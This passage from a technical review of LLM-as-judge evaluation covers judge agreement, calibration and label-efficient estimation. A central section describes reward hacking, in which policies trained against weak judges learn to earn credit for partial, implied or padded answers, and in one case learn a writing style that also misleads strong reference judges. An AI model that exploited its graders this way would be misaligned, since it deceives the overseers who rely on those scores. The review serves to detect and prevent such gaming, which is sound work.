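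A checklist can raise agreement because mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel when the judge's verdicts are averaged. If $k$ criteria all reflect the same underlying quality, and two judges' verdicts on each one correlate at $r$ with independent errors, their averages correlate at

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With three criteria and $r = 0.70$, the judges' averages correlate at 0.875. Choi and colleagues' checklists have 3.3 criteria on average, so their judges may have agreed noticeably less about single criteria than about whole answers. If the criteria measure unrelated things, averaging them does not raise the correlation.

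This makes the lower figures from Verma and colleagues seem less worrying, because those figures compare single criteria. It also explains part of the contrast with *Beyond Recall*, where each judge gives one digit and must decide for itself what separates the "right domain" from the "general direction". Gulaya reports that judges disagreed most about these middle grades.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more detailed checklist. AI agents investigate ten hacked computers and write reports on what happened and how to repair the damage. Security experts split the expected findings into 280 checkpoints. For each checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro separately award up to three points for detecting the problem and up to two for the plan to fix it. The published score is the average of the three judges' scores.

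An average like this doesn't show how far the judges agreed. The checkpoint scores 67% whether they award 3, 2 and 1 for a detection or 2 each, so an evaluator who plans a rescore should keep the separate scores.

### What a reference answer does

Surprisingly, judges in *AgentJudgeBench* agreed less when they could see the correct answer. The average pair of judges gave the same verdict 92.6% of the time without the reference answer and 79.1% with it, and kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.42.

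Verma and colleagues attribute the higher agreement without a reference to the instruction to give 1 by default. Based on the average agreement and kappa, two judges with the same habits would have agreed by chance on an estimated 83% of verdicts without a reference and 64% with one. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for the difference between the tasks. With a reference, judges had many more departures from the correct plan to consider, and they disagreed over how much each one mattered. Across the six judges, average alignment on the order of calls ranged from 64% to 86% with a reference and from 79% to 81% without one.

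Giving a judge a reference can also change its behaviour whether the reference is right or wrong. In a test on plans by Llama 3.3 70B, Verma and colleagues replaced the correct reference plan with one for a different task. QwQ-32B then scored about as well as it did with no reference, so it seems to have ignored the wrong plan. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's alignment on hard requests was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference, and 84.6% with none.

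They conclude that Gemini anchors to whatever reference it receives. It seems more likely that having any reference at all made Gemini stricter, because a judge that really compared each plan with one for an unrelated task would have failed nearly all of them, and its alignment would have fallen sharply. The evidence is also a little weak, because the main results give Gemini 82.2% for what appears to be the same condition with the right reference.

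*Beyond Recall* also gave its judges a reference, the real passage from the book, but its panel's agreement reached only 0.66. A reference gives the right answer, but judges still have to decide how much credit a partly right answer deserves. When a panel and a weak judge disagree despite having a reference, one possible cause to check is a rubric with no rule for partial credit.

### Habits with the scale

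When judges disagreed over tool plans, one of them had usually given a score of 0.5. Verma and colleagues found this in about 95% of disagreements between the pair of judges that agreed most, and about 97% between the pair that agreed least. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave opposite scores (0 and 1) on only about 1% of criteria. Their most common disagreement, on 18% of criteria, was a 1 from Sonnet and a stricter 0.5 from GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model.

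A judge's size doesn't predict how often it gives half marks. With a reference, GPT-5.4 gave 0.5 on 28% of criteria and GPT-OSS-20B on 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 12%. These differences can keep kappa low between two judges even when they identify the same faults.

Turning half marks into a pass or fail might remove some of this disagreement, but the evaluator has to choose the rule in advance. Verma and colleagues converted each half mark to whichever result matched the program's score, so every half mark counted as correct. This favored the judges that gave the most half marks and moved GPT-OSS-20B from fifth place to first. Treating all half marks as failures, or leaving those criteria out, would be a fairer test.

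### Chance variation within each judge

Two judges can't agree closely if either of them disagrees with itself. If repeated runs of one judge correlate at $R_1$ and repeated runs of the other at $R_2$, and this variation is random, the correlation between the judges is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{stable}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $r_{\text{stable}}$ is the correlation between the scores they would give on average over many runs. Suppose a panel repeats itself at 0.9 and a weak judge at 0.7. Even if they hold identical views on average, their scores will correlate at only about 0.79. Averaging several runs of the weak judge would raise this limit.

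Verma and colleagues changed the temperature of a Qwen3-32B judge and found that its alignment moved by at most 0.6 points. In a second test with GPT-OSS-120B, it moved by at most 0.25 points. Each figure averages over thousands of plans, so it would stay about the same even if many single verdicts flipped in both directions. A rescore therefore needs repeated scores for at least a sample of the same artifacts.

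### Agreement with people

None of these studies had both people and several judge models independently score the same long answers. Neither *Beyond Recall* nor *Magis-Bench* compares its scores with human scores. To check that their judges recognise excellent work, Pires and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the marking guide and had it write answers. All four judges gave these answers at least 9.87 out of 10 on average. This confirms that the judges follow the guide, but not that they would notice a legal error the guide doesn't mention.

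Choi and colleagues asked four people to rate how appropriate GPT-5-mini's verdicts were for the 250 answers, and report a correlation of 0.82. The raters saw each verdict before assessing it, so a plausible explanation could have swayed them. Asking them to score the answers first would have been a harder test. Where agreement was low, it was usually because the judge had matched keywords superficially or been too lenient.

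In *AgentJudgeBench*, one person checked the program's 480 scores for 120 plans and accepted 92.7% of them. This person saw the scores before deciding. Verma and colleagues replaced the 35 rejected scores with the person's own and measured the judges again. GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the corrected scores, at 79.4%, ahead of all three closed models, and QwQ-32B dropped from first place to third.

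Changing 35 of 480 scores by at most one point each can move a judge's alignment by no more than 7.3 percentage points. But alignment reportedly fell by more than that for four of the six judges, including by 10.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either the calculation also changed something else or it contains a mistake.

On the technical answers that Yang and colleagues used, human raters agreed with one another slightly less than the best judge agreed with the human labels. A weak judge may therefore disagree with a panel on such answers no more than another person would.

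Judges can also agree far more closely with one another than with people. In *EnterpriseClawBench*, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 ranked visual work much alike, but Sonnet's scores didn't follow human ones on the small sample that people rated. An evaluator who checked only whether the two judges agreed would have missed this. If people independently scored even a few dozen of the rescored artifacts before seeing any judge's verdict, their scores would provide evidence that adding more model judges can't.

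## What happens when artifacts were optimised against the weak judge

Most of the rescored work described so far had not been optimised against the judge that rescored it. When developers train a system on a weak judge's scores, or someone generates many drafts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the score reflects how well the work suits that judge as well as how good the work is. Evaluators separate the two by comparing the weak judge's score with a strong panel's and measuring the gap.

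### How scattered errors become targets

Simply choosing the draft that a weak judge scores highest tends to select one it overrates, even if the judge doesn't overrate drafts on average. Suppose someone writes 100 drafts whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1 point and averages zero. The top-scoring draft will score about 3.5 points above the average draft. Only half of that lead comes from higher quality, so the judge overrates the winner by about 1.8 points. With ten drafts, it would overrate the winner by about 1.1 points.

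Training can do more damage because it repeats the selection thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, a model (called the *policy*) writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the policy more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. If the judge wrongly rewards a feature, the policy can learn to produce it every time, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

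Errors that don't depend on the answer are much less harmful, because the policy can't learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and judges. In theory, random errors scale the learning signal by one minus the sum of the two error rates, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two systems when they are rescored. One of the reviewed experiments flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, and the policy still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A flaw that was rewarded only half the time did not cause such a drop.

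A judge's accuracy on ordinary work is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable it will be when a policy is trained against it. A rare error may matter more than a common one if the policy can reproduce only the rare one.

### Proxy and reference scores

The *proxy score* is the score that training maximises. The *reference score*, which some papers call the gold score, comes from something the model was not trained on, such as an answer key or a stronger judge. Mathematics with known answers gives the clearest comparison between the two. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model trained on a judge's verdicts on its solutions to school mathematics problems. The share of solutions the judge passed rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share with correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

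The original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 89% of those it gave after one round. The judge's pass rate didn't become inflated in a control that rewarded matching the answer key instead, so the inflation came from optimising against the judge rather than from training itself.

Open-ended work has no answer key, so a stronger judge has to provide the reference score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to provide reference scores for answers to medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted list of yes/no criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, four times, once for each combination of subject and training judge. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B.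 The reference panel had no part in training. All the judges used the same rubrics and grading prompt.

### The weak judge before training

To choose the two training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates with the panel's majority vote. They used the untrained Qwen model's answers to 1,000 questions in each subject. The table shows three of the candidates, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

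| Judge and subject | Agrees with panel | False positives | False negatives | Pass rate compared with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | +1.6 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% | +3.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | +3.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% | +15.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, medicine | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | +36.1 points |
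| Qwen3-30B-A3B, science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% | +29.5 points |

The percentages for agreement, false positives and false negatives are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100% in every row, apart from rounding. The paper calls the false positives and false negatives "rates", although that word usually means shares of the criteria that the panel rejected and accepted, respectively.

The judge's leniency is its pass rate minus the panel's. The criteria that both accept cancel out, leaving the judge's false positives minus its false negatives. For GPT-4o-mini, this is $10.3 - 6.8 = 3.5$ points in medicine and $19.8 - 4.4 = 15.4$ points in science. These figures count every criterion equally, so the bias in the weighted training score may differ.

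The 6.8% and 10.3% are shares of all the medical criteria, and reading them as conditional error rates would make the judge look much better than it is. If the panel passes 30% of the criteria, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejects $6.8/30 \approx 23\%$ of those the panel passes and wrongly accepts $10.3/70 \approx 15\%$ of those the panel rejects. At these rates, the judge would shrink a true difference between systems to about 0.63 of its size, whereas the misreading would give 0.83.

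The 3.5 points in medicine also understate how often the judge is wrong. It disagrees with the panel on 17.1% of criteria, but most of these errors cancel out in the average. Training upsets that balance because the policy learns to produce more of what the judge wrongly credits and less of what it wrongly rejects.

### The exploitation rate

A rising proxy score can mean real improvement, reward hacking or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at criteria that the training judge has just started to credit, and ask how many of them the panel rejects. For criterion $k$ of question $i$ at checkpoint $t$, let $N_{i,k}^{(t)}$ be 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. Let $U_{i,k}^{(t)}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. With weights $w_{i,k}$, the exploitation rate is

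$$\text{exploitation rate}(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}\,U_{i,k}^{(t)}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}^{(t)}}.$$

If the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the first and the last, the rate is $6/10$, or 60%.

Requiring unanimity makes this measure cautious, because it excludes any criterion that even one panel member accepts. The reference score also uses unanimous verdicts. If that means a criterion earns credit only when all three judges accept it, the reference score is lower than it would be under a majority vote, and some of the gap between the two scores comes from this rule.

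Some of the newly earned credit was for criteria that every panel member thought the answer had missed. On 300 test questions in each subject, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science during the runs with the weak judge. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Part of the rise could come from chance, because a criterion also counts as newly credited when a small change of wording happens to flip the judge's verdict. Once real improvement slows down, such flips make up more of the new credit, and a weak judge gets more of them wrong. The panel's scores are firmer evidence that training had stopped helping. In the weak medical run, the panel's reference score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% and then slipped to 36.0%, still well above where it started, while the training judge's score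 kept climbing.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The grader was GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member.

| Training step | Trained on the weak judge | Trained on the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
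| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak run peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its scores give 19%.) The strong run levelled off at a higher score. This supports the panel's account, although each curve comes from a single training run and the weak run's drop was only 1.5 points. The weak judge was still useful, since the model trained on it ended with about 60% of the improvement that the strong judge produced.

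The weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Another model sorted 53,447 incorrect credits into three groups. In 36.0%, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as naming two items when the rubric asked for three. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. An evaluator with only a weak judge could therefore start by checking criteria that ask for several things.

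Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. Within each run, this signal correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of when they did. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no reason to stop. The method needs the policy's word probabilities, so an outsider who has only the finished artifacts cannot use it.

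### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give worse work a higher score if the rubric leaves out something that matters. Rescoring with a stronger judge and the same rubric can't reveal the omission.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such failures by comparing the medical model trained on the strong judge with the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

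The rubrics probably explain this. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. As answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, the satisfaction rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind of criterion and fell slightly for the second. A longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric asks for, and it loses little if some of its claims are false.

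In the comparison without a rubric, however, the judges were told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions may be sensible, but they favour the untrained model's short answers. On HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers grew less, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. There is good evidence that the rubric missed real faults, but the 78.4% figure probably depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

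In both medicine and science, the overall rating given without a rubric fell less after training on the strong judge than after training on the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

The earlier HealthBench check is good evidence about the judge's failures but poor evidence about the rubric's, because it uses rubrics too, and 76.1% of their weight rewards responses for what they include. An evaluator who suspects that a system was trained on a rubric should therefore collect at least some scores without it, or add criteria that penalise padding and false claims.

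### Why the change in the gap matters more than its size

Two judges can give different scores to work that nobody has optimised, simply because one is more lenient. The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, avoid interpreting it and look at how the gap changes during training. Suppose the work has quality $q_t$ at step $t$, and each judge adds a fixed bias:

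$$P_t = q_t + b_P, \qquad G_t = q_t + b_G.$$

The gap between the proxy score $P_t$ and the reference score $G_t$ is then $b_P - b_G$ at every step, however much the work improves, so a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap grow.

Real judges also stretch or compress differences in quality, so the gap between their scores can grow or shrink when the work genuinely improves. Suppose a weak judge shrinks true differences to 0.63 of their size and a strong one to 0.85. If the share of criteria that the work truly meets rises by 20 points, the weak score rises by 12.6 and the strong score by 17, so the weak judge's lead narrows by 4.4 points. If the weak judge spreads its scores more widely than the strong one, its lead widens. But if both judges' error rates are fixed and the same for every criterion, genuine improvement can't raise one score while lowering the other. Scores moving in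 opposite directions are therefore better evidence of hacking than a widening gap.

Yang and colleagues found that scores from GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 diverged when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the model's answers to questions from a benchmark it wasn't training on. In medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

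The verdicts on individual criteria show the same pattern. At step 600 in medicine, GPT-4o-mini credited but Sonnet rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse happened for only 2.5%. The later answers to the science questions consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them hit the length limit. Some of the fall in Sonnet's score may come from answers being cut off, but that is still a failure that GPT-4o-mini didn't penalise.

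Yang and colleagues acknowledge one weak point in the argument. A fixed bias in Sonnet's scoring cancels out, but if its errors change with the style of the answers, its score could fall without a matching loss of quality. This could happen if, for example, Sonnet started to score lists too harshly.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is to hide a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single trick earns credit every time. Hiding about half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The gain in medicine may be chance, because they repeated this setting only once, for a smaller medical model, and the two runs differed by 3.1 points (26.2% and 23.1%). The larger gain in science is more convincing.

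### The judge's ability, or its distance from the policy

Some judges resist hacking for longer than others. This may be because hacking depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's, or because it depends on the judge alone. The two explanations lead to different advice because, if the first is right, a judge that works today will fail as the systems it scores improve.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's scores rose while the model's accuracy fell, and hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge. But weakening the judge also increases its distance from the policy, so either the weakness or the distance could explain this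 result.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against various judges on school mathematics. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. To measure how badly a judge was fooled, Wang used the share of wrong answers it accepted, $\mathrm{FPR}$, and the same share before training, $\mathrm{FPR}_0$:

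$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}.$$

The fooled fraction $h$ is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers at the same rate as at first and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, a Qwen judge with three billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and about 86% later, so $h \approx 0.81$. The table shows the later level for five judges of that policy. AUC here measures how well a judge told correct solutions from wrong ones before training.

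| Judge | AUC before training | Fooled fraction later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, the fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and only −0.30 with the difference in ability between judge and policy. A comparison that Wang planned in advance is also evidence against explaining the results by the gap between judge and policy. It paired a 3B judge with a 0.5B policy about one-sixth its size, and a 7B judge with a 1.5B policy about one-fifth its size. If the gap determined how quickly training fooled a judge, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool as the 7B judge. Training fooled the 3B judge 2.6 times sooner by one threshold and 3.5 times sooner by another.

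With 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally rule out either explanation. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Mahmoud and colleagues kept GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge and trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for all three. Larger policies didn't exploit the judge noticeably more, which favours the second explanation, but each size had only one run and no policy was close to today's best models.

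A judge's accuracy before training is still only a rough guide to how much training will fool it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B had almost the same AUC, but training fooled OLMo-2 much more. What the judge reads also matters. When Kenton and colleagues added a second player that criticised each solution, the same Flash Lite judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. They had to limit the length of the criticism because the critic otherwise learned to win by writing more.

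### When the strong judges are fooled too

All of these comparisons depend on the reference judges not being fooled by what fooled the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the reference judge was fooled too. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, and the training judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to imitate its scores. When the training judges scored without reasoning first, the proxy score rose while the reference score fell, which is the usual pattern.

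When the training judges reasoned before scoring, both the weak and strong scores rose because the policies had learned a way of writing that misled judges instead of doing what the user asked. This writing also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A policy based on the small Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of that benchmark's creative-writing comparisons and ranked above much more capable models. An evaluator looking for a growing gap between weak and strong scores would have missed the problem.

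This case is harder than most because the training judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and probably inherited its blind spots. A panel of judges from several developers should share fewer of them. In Wang's experiment, wrong answers that fooled the weakest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges did so more often. These were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

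Even when the reference judge shares only some of the weak judge's errors, the gap between their scores understates how much the weak judge overrates the winner. In the 100-draft example, the weak judge overrated the winner by about 1.8 points. If a strong judge's errors are equally large and correlate at 0.6 with the weak judge's, it will overrate the same draft by about 1.1 points. The gap between the judges is then only 0.7 points, well under half of the weak judge's error.

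A growing gap is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a small gap is of sound optimised work. The exploitation rate leaves out any trick that fools even one panel member, so Mahmoud and colleagues call their figures a lower bound. This is true only relative to the panel's judgement, because the panel can also wrongly reject a criterion. To measure how well the judges agreed with medical and science experts, they used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

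Measured against the experts' grades, the panel was hardly better than the strong training judge. The experts also graded ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, not answers from the trained policies. If a trick had fooled the whole panel, it would show up in the criteria that all three judges began to accept late in training, so a few dozen expert grades would be most useful there.

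## How to put weak and strong scores on one scale

A table shouldn't put a weak judge's scores and a panel's scores in the same column, even if nobody optimised the work to score well. Suppose the weak judge passes 95% of the criteria that an artifact meets and 30% of those it misses, while the panel passes 92% and 7%. System A meets 60% of its criteria and gets 69% from the weak judge. System B meets 65% and gets about 62% from the panel. A table of these two scores would put System A almost 7 points ahead, although it meets fewer of its criteria.

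Subtracting one score from the other can also mislead, because the gap depends on how good the report is. With the same two judges, the weak score is 19 points above the panel's for a report that meets 20% of its criteria, but only 5 points above for one that meets 90%. A reader could take the smaller gap as a sign of better agreement, although neither judge has changed. Zheng and colleagues warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that absolute scores are likely to fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changes.

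### A small audit before any conversion

The cheapest repair starts by checking whether one judge's scores could be converted to the other's scale at all. Zhang and Yang designed an audit that does this when one judge replaces another, but an evaluator can also use it to compare a weak judge with a panel. Both judges score a fixed set of anchors, with repeats, which takes about 200 calls. The evaluator then reads down the table below and acts on the first warning sign.

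| Question | Warning sign on the anchors | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores are the same, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed by more than chance? | Kendall's tau between the judges is below each judge's tau with its own repeat run | Rescore the work, or keep the old judge |
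| Has only the origin moved? | The judges disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

To calibrate, the evaluator fits a conversion to the anchors and applies it to all the other scores. Zhang and Yang tried this with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. On 220 proposals, the conversion reduced disagreement about pass or fail from 32.7% to 19.1%. They used a curve that never reverses the order of two scores, so it could not change which proposals made the top 30%.

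Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds by convention and settled them after they had much of their data. They tested the audit on the GPT pair and a DeepSeek pair, and report that it correctly recommended calibration both times. But they had fixed only the separation and pass-mark thresholds in advance. On the anchors, the two GPT versions had a tau of 0.85 with each other, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 they had with their own repeat runs, so applying the second row of the table would have meant rescoring.

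The Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs fail the same test. This is expected, because two equally noisy judges with any real difference between them should agree with each other less than with themselves, and the test makes no allowance for differences too small to matter. A more informative measure is how many more selections change when the judge is switched than when the same judge is rerun. Switching GPT versions replaced 27.3% of the top 30%, while running GPT-5.5 twice replaced 18.2%, so only about 9 points came from the switch.

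About 24 anchors were enough for judges that used their scale normally, provided the set deliberately included both clean and flawed work. When Zhang and Yang drew eight anchors at random, 62% of the draws could not be used to measure the separation between clean and flawed work. Anchors can also understate how much judges disagree. The GPT versions disagreed about pass or fail on only 12.5% of anchors, far less than on the 220 proposals.

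Calibration can make scores worse. Gemma 3 gave the anchors only scores from 6 to 8, which was too narrow a range to fit a reliable line. A line fitted to 40 anchors raised the average difference between Gemma 3's and Gemma 4's scores on other proposals from 1.01 to 1.20 points. For Qwen, the same method lowered the difference from 0.83 to 0.81. An evaluator should therefore test any conversion on artifacts that were not used to fit it.

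A weak judge often comes from a different model family than the panel's members, which makes a simple conversion less likely to work. Across Zhang and Yang's twelve cross-family pairs, the median tau was 0.30, and changing the judge replaced 40% to 77% of the top group. With results like these, it is sensible to publish both sets of scores unconverted if both judges have already scored everything.

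### Correcting for known error rates

For yes/no criteria, an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work back from the measured share to the true one. Solving the earlier formula for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1},$$

where $q$ is the share of criteria the judge passes, $Se$ its sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, a measured 75.5% becomes

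$$\frac{0.755 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} = \frac{0.455}{0.65} = 70\%.$$

The correction removes the bias but increases the random error, because it divides that error by the same denominator. When the denominator is small, a standard error of 2.5 points in the measured share becomes much larger in the corrected share.

| $Se + Sp - 1$ | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.9 points |
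| 0.65 | 3.8 points |
| 0.21 | 12 points |
| 0.05 | 50 points |

At zero, the judge's scores contain no information to recover.

These figures treat the error rates as known exactly, but evaluators have to estimate them from labelled work. If the estimates are independent, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + (1-p)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Sp) + p^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Se)}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

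In the 70% example, estimating each rate from 100 labelled criteria raises the standard error from 3.8 to about 5 points.

A denominator of 0.21 is realistic. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Suppose a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25%, which give a denominator of 0.21, passes 94.4% of a system's feedback. The corrected share is 92.4%, but it rises to 97% if the judge's sensitivity is really 95%, so an error of one percentage point in the sensitivity changes the result by almost five points.

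The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new work as on the labelled work, which is unlikely if developers trained the system against that judge. If the rates differ between kinds of criteria, such as formatting and reasoning, the evaluator can estimate the rates for each kind, correct each share separately and combine the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes true and false positive rates in its estimate and offers a stratified version for judges whose accuracy varies in this way. A corrected share above 100% or below 0% may mean that the assumed rates are wrong, although chance can also cause it.

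### Combining many weak scores with a few labels

Jain and colleagues extended the correction to several judges and systems at once. Each of the 14 models wrote feedback and judged the feedback from all 14, which gave 196 measured shares. They then used regression to estimate the 14 true shares and 28 error rates that best explained these measurements. They constrained the solution with human labels for some of the systems, because without them the regression mostly reproduced the judges' leniency.

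| Method | Largest error, in points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Rejection if any four judges object | 2.8 |
| Regression with no human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labelled systems | 1.2 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because people had labelled only six systems, and using five for calibration left one for testing. The 1.2 is therefore the average of six errors, one per system, and the 2.8 is the largest of them. Five of the six systems also had nearly the same share of valid feedback, between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each system matches the average of the other five would give an average error of about 2.3 points without any judge. The regression does better, but it needs testing on systems that vary more in quality. Labelling five of the systems took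 people about 200 hours.

*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't need error rates. The weak judge scores a large number of artifacts, and people label a small random sample from the same system, which the weak judge also scores. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j),$$

where $\tilde s$ is the weak judge's score, $s$ is the label, $N$ is the number of unlabelled artifacts and $n$ is the number of labelled ones. The first term is the weak judge's average, and the second is its average error on the labelled sample, with the sign reversed.

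For example, the weak judge might pass 75.5% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, it passes 149 and people pass 137, a difference of 6 points. Subtracting this difference from 75.5% gives an estimate of 69.5%. With the error rates from the earlier example, the estimate's standard error would be about 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the 200 human labels alone.

The method works with both graded scores and yes/no verdicts, even if the judge's bias differs from system to system. However, each system needs its own random sample of labelled reports. Labelling only the reports on which the judges disagree would exaggerate the weak judge's average error.

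### How many labels a weak judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much such methods can gain. If yes/no verdicts and labels have a correlation of $\rho$, each label can be worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone, however many weak verdicts there are. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, 0.7 gives 1.96 and 0.9 gives 5.3. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can beat this limit if the evaluator draws the labelled sample at random and treats the judge as a black box.

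They then consider a judge that agrees with the labels no more often than the evaluated system succeeds. For such a judge, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so using it can at best halve the number of labels needed.

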